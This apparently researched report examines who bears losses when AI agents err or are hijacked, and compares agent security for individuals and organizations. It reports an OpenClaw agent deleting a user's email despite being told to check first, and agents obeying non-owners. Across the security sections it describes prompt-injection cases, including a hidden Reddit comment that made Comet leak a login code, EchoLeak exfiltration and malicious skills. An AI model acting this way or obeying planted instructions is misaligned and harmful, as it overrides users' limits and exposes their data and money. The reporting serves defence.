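The directive does not cover purely financial losses or invasions of privacy by themselves. If a hijacked agent deleted the buyer's family photos, the buyer might recover the cost of restoring them. If the agent sent $2,000 to a fraudster, the directive would probably not apply, because the buyer would have lost only money.

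When the directive does apply, it favors claimants. A developer cannot use its contract to avoid liability, and an attacker's involvement does not reduce what the developer owes if a defect also contributed. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect when technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove. A court can still reduce the compensation if the user was partly to blame. It is unsettled whether susceptibility to prompt injection is a defect. No developer can yet fully protect its agents against it, so a court would have to decide how much safety people are entitled to expect.

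Member states have until December 9 to put the directive into national law. If a country misses that deadline, a private claimant there generally cannot rely on the directive directly against another private party. The claimant would have to ask a court to interpret existing national law in line with the directive.

OpenAI released dots in the EEA on December 2, a week before the directive's cut-off, so the first European version may fall under the older rules. But the directive treats a substantially modified product as new from the date of the change, and a software update can count as a substantial modification. OpenAI has already changed the models behind dots, so any exemption may not last long.

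### The United Kingdom

The new directive does not apply in Great Britain, but British banks have to refund some payments that customers authorized. Since October 2024, they have had to reimburse customers who are tricked into sending a domestic bank transfer to a fraudster, up to £85,000 per claim. Unless the customer was vulnerable, a bank can deduct up to £100 and can refuse a claim if the customer was grossly negligent. The rules also protect very small businesses and charities.

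These rules could help the laptop buyer even if the payment counts as authorized. The bank might object that the fraudster deceived the agent, not the customer. A regulator or court could treat deceiving someone's agent as deceiving that person, but this is unsettled too.

In guidance issued in 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority advised businesses that they are responsible for their AI agents' dealings with customers, just as they are for their employees', even if another company supplied the agent. The authority can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law.

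A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in 2024, when it ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Both the guidance and the ruling concern a company's agent that deals with the public, so they are less useful to a consumer whose own agent made the mistake.

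### A small firm and a large company

If the buyer is a six-person American firm, its bank account falls outside Regulation E, which protects accounts that people hold mainly for personal or household purposes. For many business transfers, state law lets the bank and its customer agree on a security procedure. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer usually bears the loss. A payment that the firm's agent made with the firm's login would probably pass the bank's checks.

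A credit card is again safer for a business. The $50 limit on unauthorized use covers business cards, though a business with ten or more employee cards from one issuer can agree to different terms. The legal right to dispute charges for goods that never arrive covers only consumer credit, so a business would depend on the card network's rules.

The firm's contract with OpenAI is unlikely to cover the loss. Six seats on ChatGPT Business at $25 each a month cost $1,800 a year, so the liability cap is $200 less than the loss. The staff time for arbitration would probably cost more than the loss.

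A large company with a negotiated contract may have the same weak rights against its bank, but it has more ways to protect itself in advance. It can ask OpenAI for a higher liability cap, ask the bank for tighter payment limits, and buy fraud insurance. Even so, it would probably write off a $2,000 loss, because a lawyer's letter to OpenAI or the bank would cost much of that amount.

| Customer | Refund from bank or card issuer | OpenAI's maximum liability under standard terms | Main unsettled point |
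|---|---|---|---|
| US individual, one year on a $20 plan | Likely by credit card; uncertain by bank transfer | $240 | Whether a hijacked agent's transfer is unauthorized |
| EU individual, personal use | Nearly all if unauthorized; uncertain if approved | No fixed cap | Whether a general permission covers this payment |
| Six-person US firm on ChatGPT Business | Possible by credit card; unlikely by bank transfer | $1,800, or nothing for a beta | Whether the agent had authority to use the card |
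| Large US company on Enterprise | Possible by credit card; bank transfer depends on contract | 12 months' fees, or nothing for a beta | Whether a negotiated cap also covers betas |

Losses to other people are a bigger risk for the large company. If its agent sends 10,000 customers' records to an attacker, those customers and several regulators may have claims against the company. The company could try to recover its costs from OpenAI, up to the cap. An individual's agent can also harm other people, but it rarely has access to that many people's data.

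### Does liability explain the order of launches?

Developers may start with individuals because individuals cannot claim much. Few people will spend weeks in arbitration over $240. A large customer has staff lawyers and can threaten to cancel a contract worth far more than the claim.

The preview clauses undermine this argument. Suppose Anthropic tests an agent with 1,000 people who have each paid $100 a month for six months. If all of them have valid claims, Anthropic could owe up to $600,000. If the 1,000 testers instead work for ten companies under the standard preview terms, it would owe at most $10,000. If the agent were an OpenAI beta, the ten companies could claim nothing. Developers that wanted to minimize their contractual liability would release the agent to organizations first and label it a preview.

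Developers sometimes release unfinished agents to organizations this way, as OpenAI did with workspace agents and Anthropic did with Cowork. The clauses reduce the developers' risk in those early releases, although neither company gave that as its reason.

Developers also have legal reasons outside the contract to avoid individual customers. The law protects consumers more than businesses, especially in Europe, and the new Product Liability Directive covers only losses suffered by individuals. But the directive excludes the financial losses that a shopping agent is most likely to cause, so it may worry makers of household robots more than OpenAI.

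A popular agent could also produce thousands of similar small claims at once. Class actions make such claims worth a lawyer's time, and mass arbitration can be expensive for a company that must pay fees in each case. Under OpenAI's terms, if 25 or more people with the same or similar lawyers file similar claims within 90 days, the arbitration service groups them into batches of up to 50. A thousand claimants would produce about 20 arbitrations, each with one hearing and one set of fees.

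Anthropic has released agents to individuals first more often than OpenAI has, even though its US consumer terms have no comparable defense against mass claims. If fear of such claims had decided who got agents first, Anthropic should have been more reluctant than OpenAI to start with individuals. It may have relied on its low liability cap or expected few claims, but its launches are poor evidence that liability determined the order.

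Liability may have contributed to the 64-day wait for dots in Europe, where consumers have stronger rights, but OpenAI also had to consider European privacy law, AI regulation and its own shortage of computing power. It did not name liability as the cause when it extended access, and it then launched dots under European consumer law with no fixed cap on what it might owe someone who uses one at home.

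## What happens when people run agents on personal accounts?

Security researchers have repeatedly hijacked the kinds of agents people run on personal accounts, and criminals have planted malware among the add-ons for one popular agent that people install themselves. Some agents are now much harder to hijack than they were in 2025. How often people lose money or data in these ways is mostly unknown, because successful attacks in a test are far easier to count than victims.

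### Anthropic's tests since August 2025

The earliest figures come from Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025). Before new safeguards were added, 23.6% of test attacks made the agent do what the attacker wanted. The safeguards cut that rate to 11.2%. For a set of browser-specific attacks, they cut it from 35.7% to zero.

The tests skipped most approvals, so subscribers who kept the default settings had an extra chance to stop an attack if they noticed it. Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", still called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that anyone should release such an agent without complete protection.

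In its next published test, in November 2025, Anthropic used an automated attacker that combined techniques known to work and had 100 tries in each test environment. The attacks succeeded 8% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 without added safeguards, 7.6% with the safeguards from August and 1.4% with new ones. The new safeguards also cut the rate for an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, from 10.7% to 2%, so a developer can make an agent considerably safer without replacing its model.

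The table follows Anthropic's results for browser use from the pilot to September 2026.

| Published | Model | Test | Success without safeguards | Success with the strongest safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Pilot version | 123 attacks in 29 scenarios | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | Automated attacker, 100 tries per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| July 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 129 environments, 10 tries each | 31.5% | 0.08% |
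| July 2026 | Opus 5 | 129 environments, 10 tries each | 3.7% | 0% |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | 110 environments, 10 tries each | 2.64% | 0% |

These rates do not form a single trend because the tests changed. Professional testers later supplied stronger attacks, and 16.7% of those attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 even with the best safeguards from November, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. The rate on the older test had been 1.4%. Anthropic has since retired the older test because no attack in it succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Fable 5, even with the extra safeguards off.

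Nearly a third of attack attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded without the set of safeguards Anthropic calls auto mode, compared with one in 1,290 with it. One part of auto mode scans what Claude reads for planted instructions, and another checks each action before Claude takes it, so an attack has to get past both.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on September 22, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, but says the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. On November 9, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1, so the model in the last row of the table is now one version old.

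An attack success rate of zero depends on who is attacking. In the September browser test, testers developed their attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then tried them on newer ones. In a much harsher coding test that month, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, trained an automated attacker on the same 40 scenarios it would later attack. When Gray Swan replaced this attacker with a stronger one, the success rate against Fable 5.1 rose from 9.26% to 56.87%. With incoming content scanned, it rose from 2.05% to 12.80%.

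Anthropic considers this test much easier for the attacker than a real attack, since criminals usually cannot practice on their victim's exact setup. The system as a whole failed more than half the time, although Fable 5.1 itself resisted every attack it received. All the successful attacks without scanning came after a separate cybersecurity filter had passed the work to Opus 4.8, but the product works the same way for customers.

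### Why a low rate can still matter

Attackers can try more than once. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. At 0.1% per attempt, it is still about 10%.

In practice the risk grows more slowly than this, because an agent that resists an attack once will often resist it again. VentureBeat reports that when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through the screen, in results from February 2026, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. If attempts were independent, at least one in 200 would almost certainly succeed. The actual success rate over 200 attempts was lower but still high, at 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

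An attacker can also target many people instead of repeatedly trying one. At a success rate of 0.1%, sending the same email to 100,000 people whose agents read their mail would hijack about 100 agents, which would be a respectable result for spam.

A subscriber's risk depends mainly on how often their agent encounters an attack. If one malicious email a month gets past the spam filter and attacks succeed 1% of the time, the chance of at least one hijacking in a year is about 11%. At a 0.1% success rate, it is about 1%. One email a month is a guess that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Attack success rates come from tests in which every agent encounters an attack, so they don't measure how often subscribers' agents encounter one.

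None of the 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1 in the September browser test succeeded, but the true success rate may not be zero. By a common statistical rule of thumb, its upper limit is three divided by the number of attempts, or about 0.3%. The real uncertainty is larger, because ten attempts in the same environment are not independent.

### Comet, fake shops and phishing

Outside researchers have also tested consumer agents, usually by demonstrating that a single attack works. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib describe an attack on Perplexity's Comet browser. Both work for Brave, which makes a competing browser and was developing a similar agent for it.

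In one demonstration, a user asks Perplexity's Comet browser to summarize a Reddit page where someone has hidden instructions in a comment. Comet follows the instructions: it finds the user's email address, fetches a one-time login code from their inbox, and posts both in a public reply. The attacker can then take over the user's Perplexity account. A sensible person would see no reason to worry about asking for a summary.

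According to the timeline in ToolsLib, Brave reported the weakness on July 25, 2025, and Perplexity made a first, incomplete fix two days later. Brave confirmed a patch on August 13, then found that it was also incomplete. Brave published the attack on August 20, so Comet's users spent at least 26 days with a weakness that both companies knew about. Brave recommended that browsers check an agent's actions against the user's request, ask before sensitive steps such as sending email, and keep the agent separate from ordinary browsing.

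Some attacks need no hidden instructions. In August 2025, the security company Guardio built a fake Walmart site and asked Comet to buy an Apple Watch there. In some runs, Comet filled in the saved address and card details and completed the purchase without asking. In others, it treated the site as suspicious or left the checkout to the user. Guardio also gave Comet a fake bank email that linked to a real phishing page. Comet opened the link and prompted the user to log in.

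The phishing test is the more worrying of the two. A person who opens a strange email might notice the sender's odd address. When an agent opens it and presents the login page, the user sees only the page, with an implied recommendation from software they trust. Guardio, which sells protection against scams, tested only an early version of one product, so its results don't establish a failure rate for consumer agents in general.

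### Are Muse and dots any safer?

Muse and dots are much newer than Comet's first version, and the closest available comparison is between their developers' models. In July 2026, Anthropic published results from a Gray Swan benchmark that British and American government institutes helped build. It contains 28 scenarios with a total of 1,130 attacks designed to make an agent do things such as leak private data, delete files or send money.

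An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark, 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.4% and 43.9% against OpenAI's smaller models. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, a higher rate than 15 attempts achieved against Claude Opus 5.

By September, Gray Swan had expanded the benchmark to 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. The attack success rate within 15 attempts was 1.0% for Fable 5.1, while Opus 5's rate rose to 4.8% on the harder set. The best model from another developer, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2%, and most others were between 24% and 53%.

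Anthropic has an obvious interest in publishing a comparison that it wins, although Gray Swan ran the September tests and Anthropic switched off its own protections against prompt injection during them. The results also do not apply directly to dots, because OpenAI launched dots on GPT-6 Astra, a later model than GPT-5.6 Sol, and gave them protections that a bare model lacks, such as the approval step for purchases. By limiting what an agent can do, a developer could sell a fairly safe one even if the underlying model is fairly easy to trick. The benchmark is better evidence that subscribers to different agents face quite different risks, and that an individual has no easy way to find out which agent is safer before choosing one.

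### OpenClaw and self-installed agents

OpenClaw, formerly called Clawdbot and Moltbot, is a free, open-source agent that people install on their own computers and connect to their email, files and messaging apps. *ClawdPwned*, an academic study of its add-ons, notes that OpenClaw had more than 141,000 stars, a rough measure of popularity, on the code-sharing site GitHub. It has no subscription, so no company decides whether individuals or organizations get it first.

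Many owners left their installations where strangers could reach them over the internet. Censys, which scans the internet for connected machines, saw the number of exposed installations grow from about 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week, according to the security company Adversa AI. CyberDesserts' *OpenClaw Security Risks* (2026) gives 135,000 for February and 63,070 live installations for March. The February and March counts may be based on different methods, so the drop does not prove that tens of thousands of owners fixed the problem.

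An exposed installation may still require a password, so it hasn't necessarily been hacked. But anyone who gets in can do a lot of damage. Adversa AI points out that OpenClaw runs with all the privileges of the person who installed it and stores passwords and access keys in plain text files, which common data-stealing programs can copy.

The add-ons, which OpenClaw calls skills, have caused more alarm. People find them on a site called ClawHub. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security company Koi checked 2,857 skills, with help from an OpenClaw agent, and found that 341, or about one in eight, were malicious. Of those, 335 included instructions for users to install a "prerequisite" that was really Atomic Stealer, a program that steals data from Macs.

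ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026), an official notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, confirms the wider problem, though not that exact number. It warns of more than 230 malicious skills that appeared on ClawHub and GitHub between January 27 and February 1. Many posed as tools for trading cryptocurrency or managing social media.

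Other scans produced quite different rates. Immersive Labs (2026) reports that the security company Snyk scanned about 4,000 skills and found malicious code in 76, or roughly 2%. Another 283 exposed passwords or keys, which can happen through carelessness. VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service, also distinguishes badly written skills from deliberately harmful ones, and says the badly written ones are increasingly common as people publish AI-written code. CyberDesserts put the malicious share at about one in twelve by the time ClawHub had passed 13,700 skills.

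A single publisher can shift these rates considerably. VirusTotal traced more than 314 malicious skills to one ClawHub user, according to Immersive Labs. At the time, anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish on ClawHub, and its main defense was to hide a skill after three people reported it. In February 2026, OpenClaw began scanning skills with VirusTotal's software, which should catch known malware but may miss harmful instructions written in plain English.

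Most of the skills that Koi found tricked the agent's owner into installing malware rather than hijacking the agent. This kind of trick is much older than AI agents, but the agent's popularity gave attackers many people to target, and its add-on system gave strangers a plausible reason to ask people to install things.

OpenClaw agents can also be too willing to follow strangers' requests. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), 20 researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had their own email accounts and file storage. In one test, the paper reports, agents complied with most requests from people who did not own them, refusing only those that looked openly suspicious, such as a request to transfer their configuration files. One researcher obtained 124 email records by pretending to be running out of time. This was a case study of a few agents, so it does not establish a failure rate.

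### Do people read what they approve?

If an agent asks before it sends an email or spends money, its user can catch a mistake that the model missed, but only by reading the request. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) surveyed and interviewed people who work in software and found that 47.7% believed they read permission requests carefully. One interviewee said it was impossible to go through them all. These are self-reports from professionals, and someone who uses a dot to organize a school fundraiser is likely to understand the requests less well.

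The study also cites a report that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its requests. A high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. Even perfectly attentive users would approve most requests from a well-behaved agent, because most of them are reasonable. The important figure is how often people approve the rare bad request, which the overall rate can't show.

Interviewees were more willing to approve an action if it fitted the task they had given the agent. This sensible habit would stop an agent from emailing a stranger while booking a restaurant, but it would not help much against the fake roofer's invoice, which fits the task exactly.

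Experiments with dark patterns, website designs that manipulate people into choices they did not intend, give some idea of how well people supervise agents. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) had participants complete some tasks alone and supervise an agent on others. The agent was OpenAI's Operator, which had avoided the most manipulation in an earlier round. Participants watched recordings of its work and could pause, let the recording continue to approve its actions, or skip ahead to object. Nobody told them that the study was about manipulation.

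Supervision helped people and agents avoid more of the tricks, but participants tended to follow what the agent was doing and overlook the rest of the page. They were also watching a short recording in a study, which probably made them more attentive than someone who starts an agent and does something else while it runs.

People also tend to accept manipulative pages as normal. *SusBench* (2025) planted dark patterns on real shopping sites, such as protection plans that shoppers had not chosen, and had 29 people use the sites. Afterwards, 25 of the 29 thought the sites were responsible for the dark patterns, because so many real shops use them. Both people and agents were especially prone to miss preselected options, tricky wording and hidden information. A user who would miss a preselected protection plan can't be relied on to notice when an agent misses it.

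These results may overstate how likely users are to notice a hijacking, because dark patterns are visible on the screen and hidden instructions are not. In the Comet demonstration, the user asked the agent for a summary and would have had to notice that it was reading their email.

Anthropic has responded by asking people less often. Claude in Chrome now approves actions automatically by default if a classifier judges them safe and consistent with the user's request, though users can go back to approving actions themselves. This avoids relying on users who may get bored of repeated requests. But the classifier checks a payment only against what the user typed, so it may approve paying a roofer who finished last month and has already been paid.

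### How many people have lost something?

The studies above show that attacks can work, and the ClawHub scans show that criminals have tried them. Neither shows how many people have lost anything. Researchers can scan every skill on a public site, but they cannot see who installed one, whether the malware ran, or what the thieves took.

In one of a few documented cases, the security company Hudson Rock reported in February 2026 that a data-stealing program had copied the OpenClaw settings from a victim's computer, including the agent's private keys and a token for controlling it. The program collected many kinds of file and was not designed specifically for OpenClaw. There was no public evidence of what the thief did with the files.

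Another loss that month involved no attacker. Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, posted that OpenClaw had started deleting her email although she had told it to check with her first. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. By her account, the agent had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it lost track of her instruction. She caught the deletions only because she was watching, and few users are better qualified to supervise an agent.

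Cases like these are too few to estimate how often they happen, and are unlikely to be representative. Experts post about their accidents, and security companies publish the infections they find. But a retired teacher whose agent pays a fake shop may report it to her bank as ordinary card fraud without mentioning the agent, which she may not know was at fault. OpenAI or Anthropic may then never hear of it.

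Privacy losses are even harder to count. If a hijacked agent forwards someone's email to a stranger, the leak won't show up on a bank statement, and the victim might not learn of it for years, if ever.

Few losses are public, which doesn't show whether they are rare or common. Millions of people now use personal agents, so a wave of large thefts would probably have attracted attention through banks, courts or the news, but small and scattered losses could easily go unnoticed.

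### Why personal accounts may be safer than they look

Individual subscribers have no security team, but an agent's developer can do some of a security team's work for all of them. During the Chrome pilot, Anthropic blocked financial sites, adult content and pirated content, which protected subscribers who would never have thought to set up a blocklist.

The strongest safeguards do not require an enterprise plan. Anthropic offers auto mode in every product that uses its browser connectors, so a Pro subscriber can have the same scanning and action checks as a bank. The checks slightly reduce privacy, because they can use a screenshot of the page and Anthropic can keep a copy in its record of the check. This may matter to someone whose agent has a medical website open.

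Because dots and Muse run in the cloud, a hijacked agent cannot reach files on its owner's laptop unless the owner has connected the laptop. OpenClaw usually runs on a machine that also holds the rest of its owner's data. A developer that hosts its own agent can also fix it without waiting for subscribers to install an update. However, running an agent on a separate computer does not protect the email account or calendar its owner has connected to it, which are often what an attacker wants.

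Approval requests for purchases are a useful last check, even if people don't read them carefully, because a hijacked agent cannot complete the payment alone. Claude in Chrome, at least during the pilot, also asked for approval before publishing anything or sharing personal data.

A personal account usually contains less worth stealing than a hospital's, so attackers who choose their targets carefully have more reason to go after the hospital.

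Personal accounts are riskier than they first appear. Attackers who send the same email to everyone reach individuals as well as organizations, and someone who gets into a person's inbox can often get into their other accounts, because most websites reset passwords by email. A $2,000 loss is also negligible for a hospital but a month's rent for many subscribers. People who run OpenClaw have just as much at stake but few of the protections that subscribers get by default, unless they set them up themselves.

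## Does having a security team protect an organization?

A security team probably protects an organization that uses agents, but nobody has measured by how much. The team can limit what an agent can access, notice trouble sooner and repair the damage afterwards. It can do much less about a flaw in the agent itself, and almost nothing about an agent that an employee uses without telling anyone. An organization has more to lose than an individual subscriber, so it can be better protected and still suffer bigger losses.

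### Who supplies the guardrails?

In their index of 30 agents, published in February 2026, Staufer and colleagues found that consumer agents usually come with some guardrails in place, such as limits on which tools the agent may use. Platforms for building workplace agents, including Zapier, Salesforce and OpenAI's AgentKit, generally offer guardrails as optional modules, and their developers publish little about any built-in ones. Seven of the 13 enterprise platforms in the index have documented guardrails that customers can set up, but no documented way of isolating the agent from other systems.

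HubSpot's Breeze, which companies use to automate sales and marketing, is a typical case. An employee creates an agent by filling in a template and decides whether it needs approval before acting. Approval is on by default, but an agent that starts automatically, for example when a customer record changes, can run without it. The agent works mostly inside the company's own databases, which limits the harm it can do elsewhere. HubSpot cannot foresee every job customers will give their agents, and customers cannot inspect the model behind them.

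This arrangement suits a company whose staff know which guardrails to turn on. A travel agency with 12 employees could buy the same platform, leave the optional guardrails off and end up with less protection than a consumer agent would have given it.

Stopping an agent can also be harder on enterprise platforms. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop a running agent on Breeze, IBM's watsonx or n8n. On some platforms the only option is to stop every agent at once, so a security team may have to interrupt the whole company's work to halt one misbehaving agent.

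### What missing documentation shows

The index has eight safety fields for each agent, such as guardrails and outside testing. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 fields across all agents, and enterprise agents had the largest share of gaps.

| Type of agent | Agents | Safety fields | Fields with no public information | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise platforms | 13 | 104 | 69 | 66% |
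| Browser agents | 5 | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| Chat agents | 12 | 96 | 42 | 44% |

The table is based on public information rather than tests of the agents, so it cannot show that enterprise agents are the least safe. The researchers recorded 45 facts about each agent from sources such as websites, documentation and published papers, and a second person checked every entry. They wrote "None found" when they could find nothing public, and "None" only when they could confirm that something did not exist. They gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

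Enterprise vendors commonly show security reports only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement, so a bank's security team may have read documents that the researchers could not get. The index also leaves out safety features of the underlying model. Nearly all of the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a platform with mostly empty fields may still benefit from a model developer's work against prompt injection.

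Some of the difference between categories probably arises because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish more about safety than most companies, and their best-known agents are chat agents. The differences among chat agents are larger than those between categories. Anthropic's Claude Code had information in all eight fields, while Manus had it in only one.

The missing test results still matter to buyers. A large company can ask a vendor for them and refuse to sign until it gets them. A small customer who buys online has only what the vendor publishes. Going by these figures, vendors publish less about enterprise platforms than about chat agents.

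### EchoLeak, a flaw that customers could not fix

Known security problems are not clearly more common in enterprise platforms or in other agents. Staufer and colleagues list incidents or reported concerns for eight of the 30 agents: three of the 13 enterprise platforms (Microsoft Copilot Studio, Google Gemini Enterprise and ServiceNow's agents) and five of the 17 others. These counts may also reflect that researchers examined some products more closely than others.

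One of the best-documented flaws affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their work email and files. *EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, describes how one email could make Copilot send a company's private data to an attacker who had no account there, without the employee clicking on anything. The attack got past a filter Microsoft had built to catch planted instructions and another defense that removed links from Copilot's answers. Copilot was working as a chatbot in this case, but a workplace agent reads the same material and can be misled in the same way.

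*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025) explains why flaws of this kind keep appearing. They can arise in any system that has access to private data, reads text an attacker might have written, and can send information out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". A workplace agent needs the first two because it would be of little use if it couldn't read email or company files.

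Aim Labs, a security research group, reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and that customers did not have to do anything. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence that criminals used it.

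The developer therefore made the repair, as it would have for someone on a $20 plan. Microsoft's corporate customers spent at least 90 days with a weakness that the company knew about, compared with at least 26 for users of Perplexity's Comet browser. Microsoft's customers were luckier than Comet's in one respect, because the details became public only after the fix.

A security team could have limited how much an attacker could steal through EchoLeak by restricting employees' access to files beforehand, although the attack would still have worked. Copilot can generally find whatever the employee using it can open, and in many companies employees can open far more than they need, such as a folder of salary reviews that someone once shared with everybody. Microsoft (2026) advises organizations using AI to reduce this oversharing and to give people and agents only the access their work requires.

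### The Vercel breach

In April 2026, Vercel, which hosts websites and apps for other companies, disclosed that attackers had reached its internal systems through an AI tool an employee used. A security team could have prevented the breach, but Vercel had never bought or reviewed the tool.

The tool was Context's AI Office Suite, whose agents prepared documents, spreadsheets and presentations, and could act in the user's other apps. Context aimed it at individuals, who signed up on their own. According to Context's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. The employee thereby connected a consumer product directly to Vercel's own Google system, whereas many reports of unsanctioned use involve a personal login.

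When someone connects an app to a Google account, Google issues the app a token that lets it into the account without the password. Trend Micro, a security company, traces the attack to malware that infected Context around February 2026. The attackers probably stole tokens belonging to some of Context's users and used one to enter the Vercel employee's work account.

From there, they got into the employee's Vercel account and read customers' environment variables, which are settings that an app needs to run and often include passwords and access keys for other services (Vercel, 2026). The attackers didn't need to trick an agent or rely on it making a mistake, because they stole the access that a user had given to its developer.

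Vercel already let customers mark a variable as sensitive, which prevents anyone from reading its value later. This limited the damage, because the attackers got only variables without that mark. Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026) quotes Vercel's first estimate that the theft affected a "limited subset of customers". Vercel then searched its logs more widely and found a small number of additional accounts.

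Google's software for organizations lets administrators block apps they have not approved, which might have prevented the breach. Context reports that Vercel's settings appear to have allowed the employee to grant such broad access. Context has an interest in pointing this out, as Vercel does in stressing that the trouble began at Context, but both can be right.

Vercel's usual review process would not have caught the problem either. Forrester's *Not A Vendor, Still A Breach* argues that the attackers exploited a "definition gap". Companies review the vendors they buy from. When an employee signs up for a consumer product, the company hasn't bought anything, so nobody thinks of the product's developer as a vendor, even though the developer can gain access to the company's email.

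Vercel's security staff were much more useful after the breach. Context had stopped an intrusion in March, hired investigators, told one affected customer and shut the product down, apparently without realizing that the intruders had taken users' tokens. It discovered the theft in April with the help of information from Vercel. Vercel also published the app's identifier so that other organizations could check whether their employees had connected it, and worked with GitHub, Microsoft and others to confirm that nobody had tampered with the software packages Vercel publishes. Vercel closed the incident on October 16, about six months after disclosing it.

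An individual whose token was taken in the same theft could have done almost none of this. They would have depended on Context to notice it and tell them, and Context noticed partly because one of the victims worked for a company with security staff.

Context reports that the intrusion did not affect its enterprise product, which ran on customers' own systems. Enterprise customers were safer in this case mainly because of where their version ran. Their security teams may have played no part in protecting them during the intrusion.

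### How often employees bring their own AI

Unsanctioned use of AI, which security companies call shadow AI, is common enough that a company should expect some of it. Most of the 2026 figures come from businesses that profit from concern about it. Verizon sells security services to organizations, and its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* combines records from nearly 100 contributors, many of which also sell security products. Microsoft sells tools for managing agents and published its figure in a report called *Cyber Pulse*. Akamai sells software that monitors employees' use of AI and promoted its findings under the title *Nearly Half of Enterprise AI Use Bypasses Corporate Security*.

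| Source | Finding | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Verizon | 67% of people using AI on company devices did so through non-corporate accounts, down from 72% a year earlier | AI services in general |
| Verizon | In the average company, more than 15% of users had unauthorized AI extensions in their browsers | Browser extensions |
| Microsoft | 29% of employees have turned to unsanctioned agents for work | Agents |
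| Akamai | Nearly half of AI use in companies bypasses corporate security | AI use in general |

Only Microsoft's figure is about agents. It counts anyone who has used an unsanctioned agent for work, which could include people who tried one only once. Microsoft's headline, that nearly one in three employees "use" unapproved agents, therefore implies more regular use than the figure shows.

Verizon's figures are also easy to misread. Verizon found that 45% of employees regularly used AI on company devices, up from 15% a year earlier, counting anyone who opened an AI service at least once every 15 days. The 45% includes employees whose use was authorized. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026) describes them as using AI "authorized or not", although its press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026),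 presents the increase as a rise in unapproved AI.

Some employers let staff use their own accounts, so a non-corporate account is not always unsanctioned. But the company can't see the work done there, because its audit logs and Compliance API cover only the accounts it manages. If a claims handler connects a personal agent to a work calendar and then leaves for a competitor, closing the handler's work login may cut off the agent's access to the calendar, but the agent's history and memories stay in the handler's own account.

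Some employees do send company data to AI services that their employers haven't approved. Verizon used records from software that detects sensitive material leaving a company, and ranks unsanctioned AI use as the third most common type of risky action by well-meaning employees. Its share rose fourfold in a year. These employees submitted source code far more often than anything else, and 3.2% of the incidents involved research or technical documents. Most of the incidents probably led to no loss, and the records show only that employees take risks, not how often those risks cause harm.

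Releasing agents to individuals first almost certainly causes a little unsanctioned use. For nearly four months in 2025, an employee who wanted Claude in Chrome for work could get it only through a personal Max subscription. But two-thirds of the AI users in Verizon's data were on non-corporate accounts even though organizations had been able to buy managed chatbots for two years. Many employees evidently use their own accounts because they already have them, or because their employer hasn't bought anything. Releasing agents to organizations and individuals on the same day would remove one reason for unsanctioned use but wouldn't address the other two. A ban like the one Gartner recommended wouldn't address them either, and it works only on devices and networks that the company controls.

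### Has anyone compared managed and personal accounts?

No available study isolates the effect of a security team on losses from agents. Even Verizon's study of more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries does not compare agents on managed accounts with agents on personal ones. The breaches it covers also happened between November 2024 and October 2025, before OpenAI released dots or Anthropic released Cowork.

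Microsoft's latest *Digital Defense Report* covers July 2025 to June 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). Its ten main takeaways include a warning that attackers now target AI systems at work and at home, and advice to manage agents' identities as carefully as people's. None of the ten compares managed accounts with unmanaged ones.

A fair test would give the same agent to similar employees doing similar work, have the security team manage only some of their accounts, and compare the losses in each group. A large company could do this while introducing an agent in stages. The test would need thousands of employees because serious losses are rare, and few security chiefs would agree to leave half of them unprotected.

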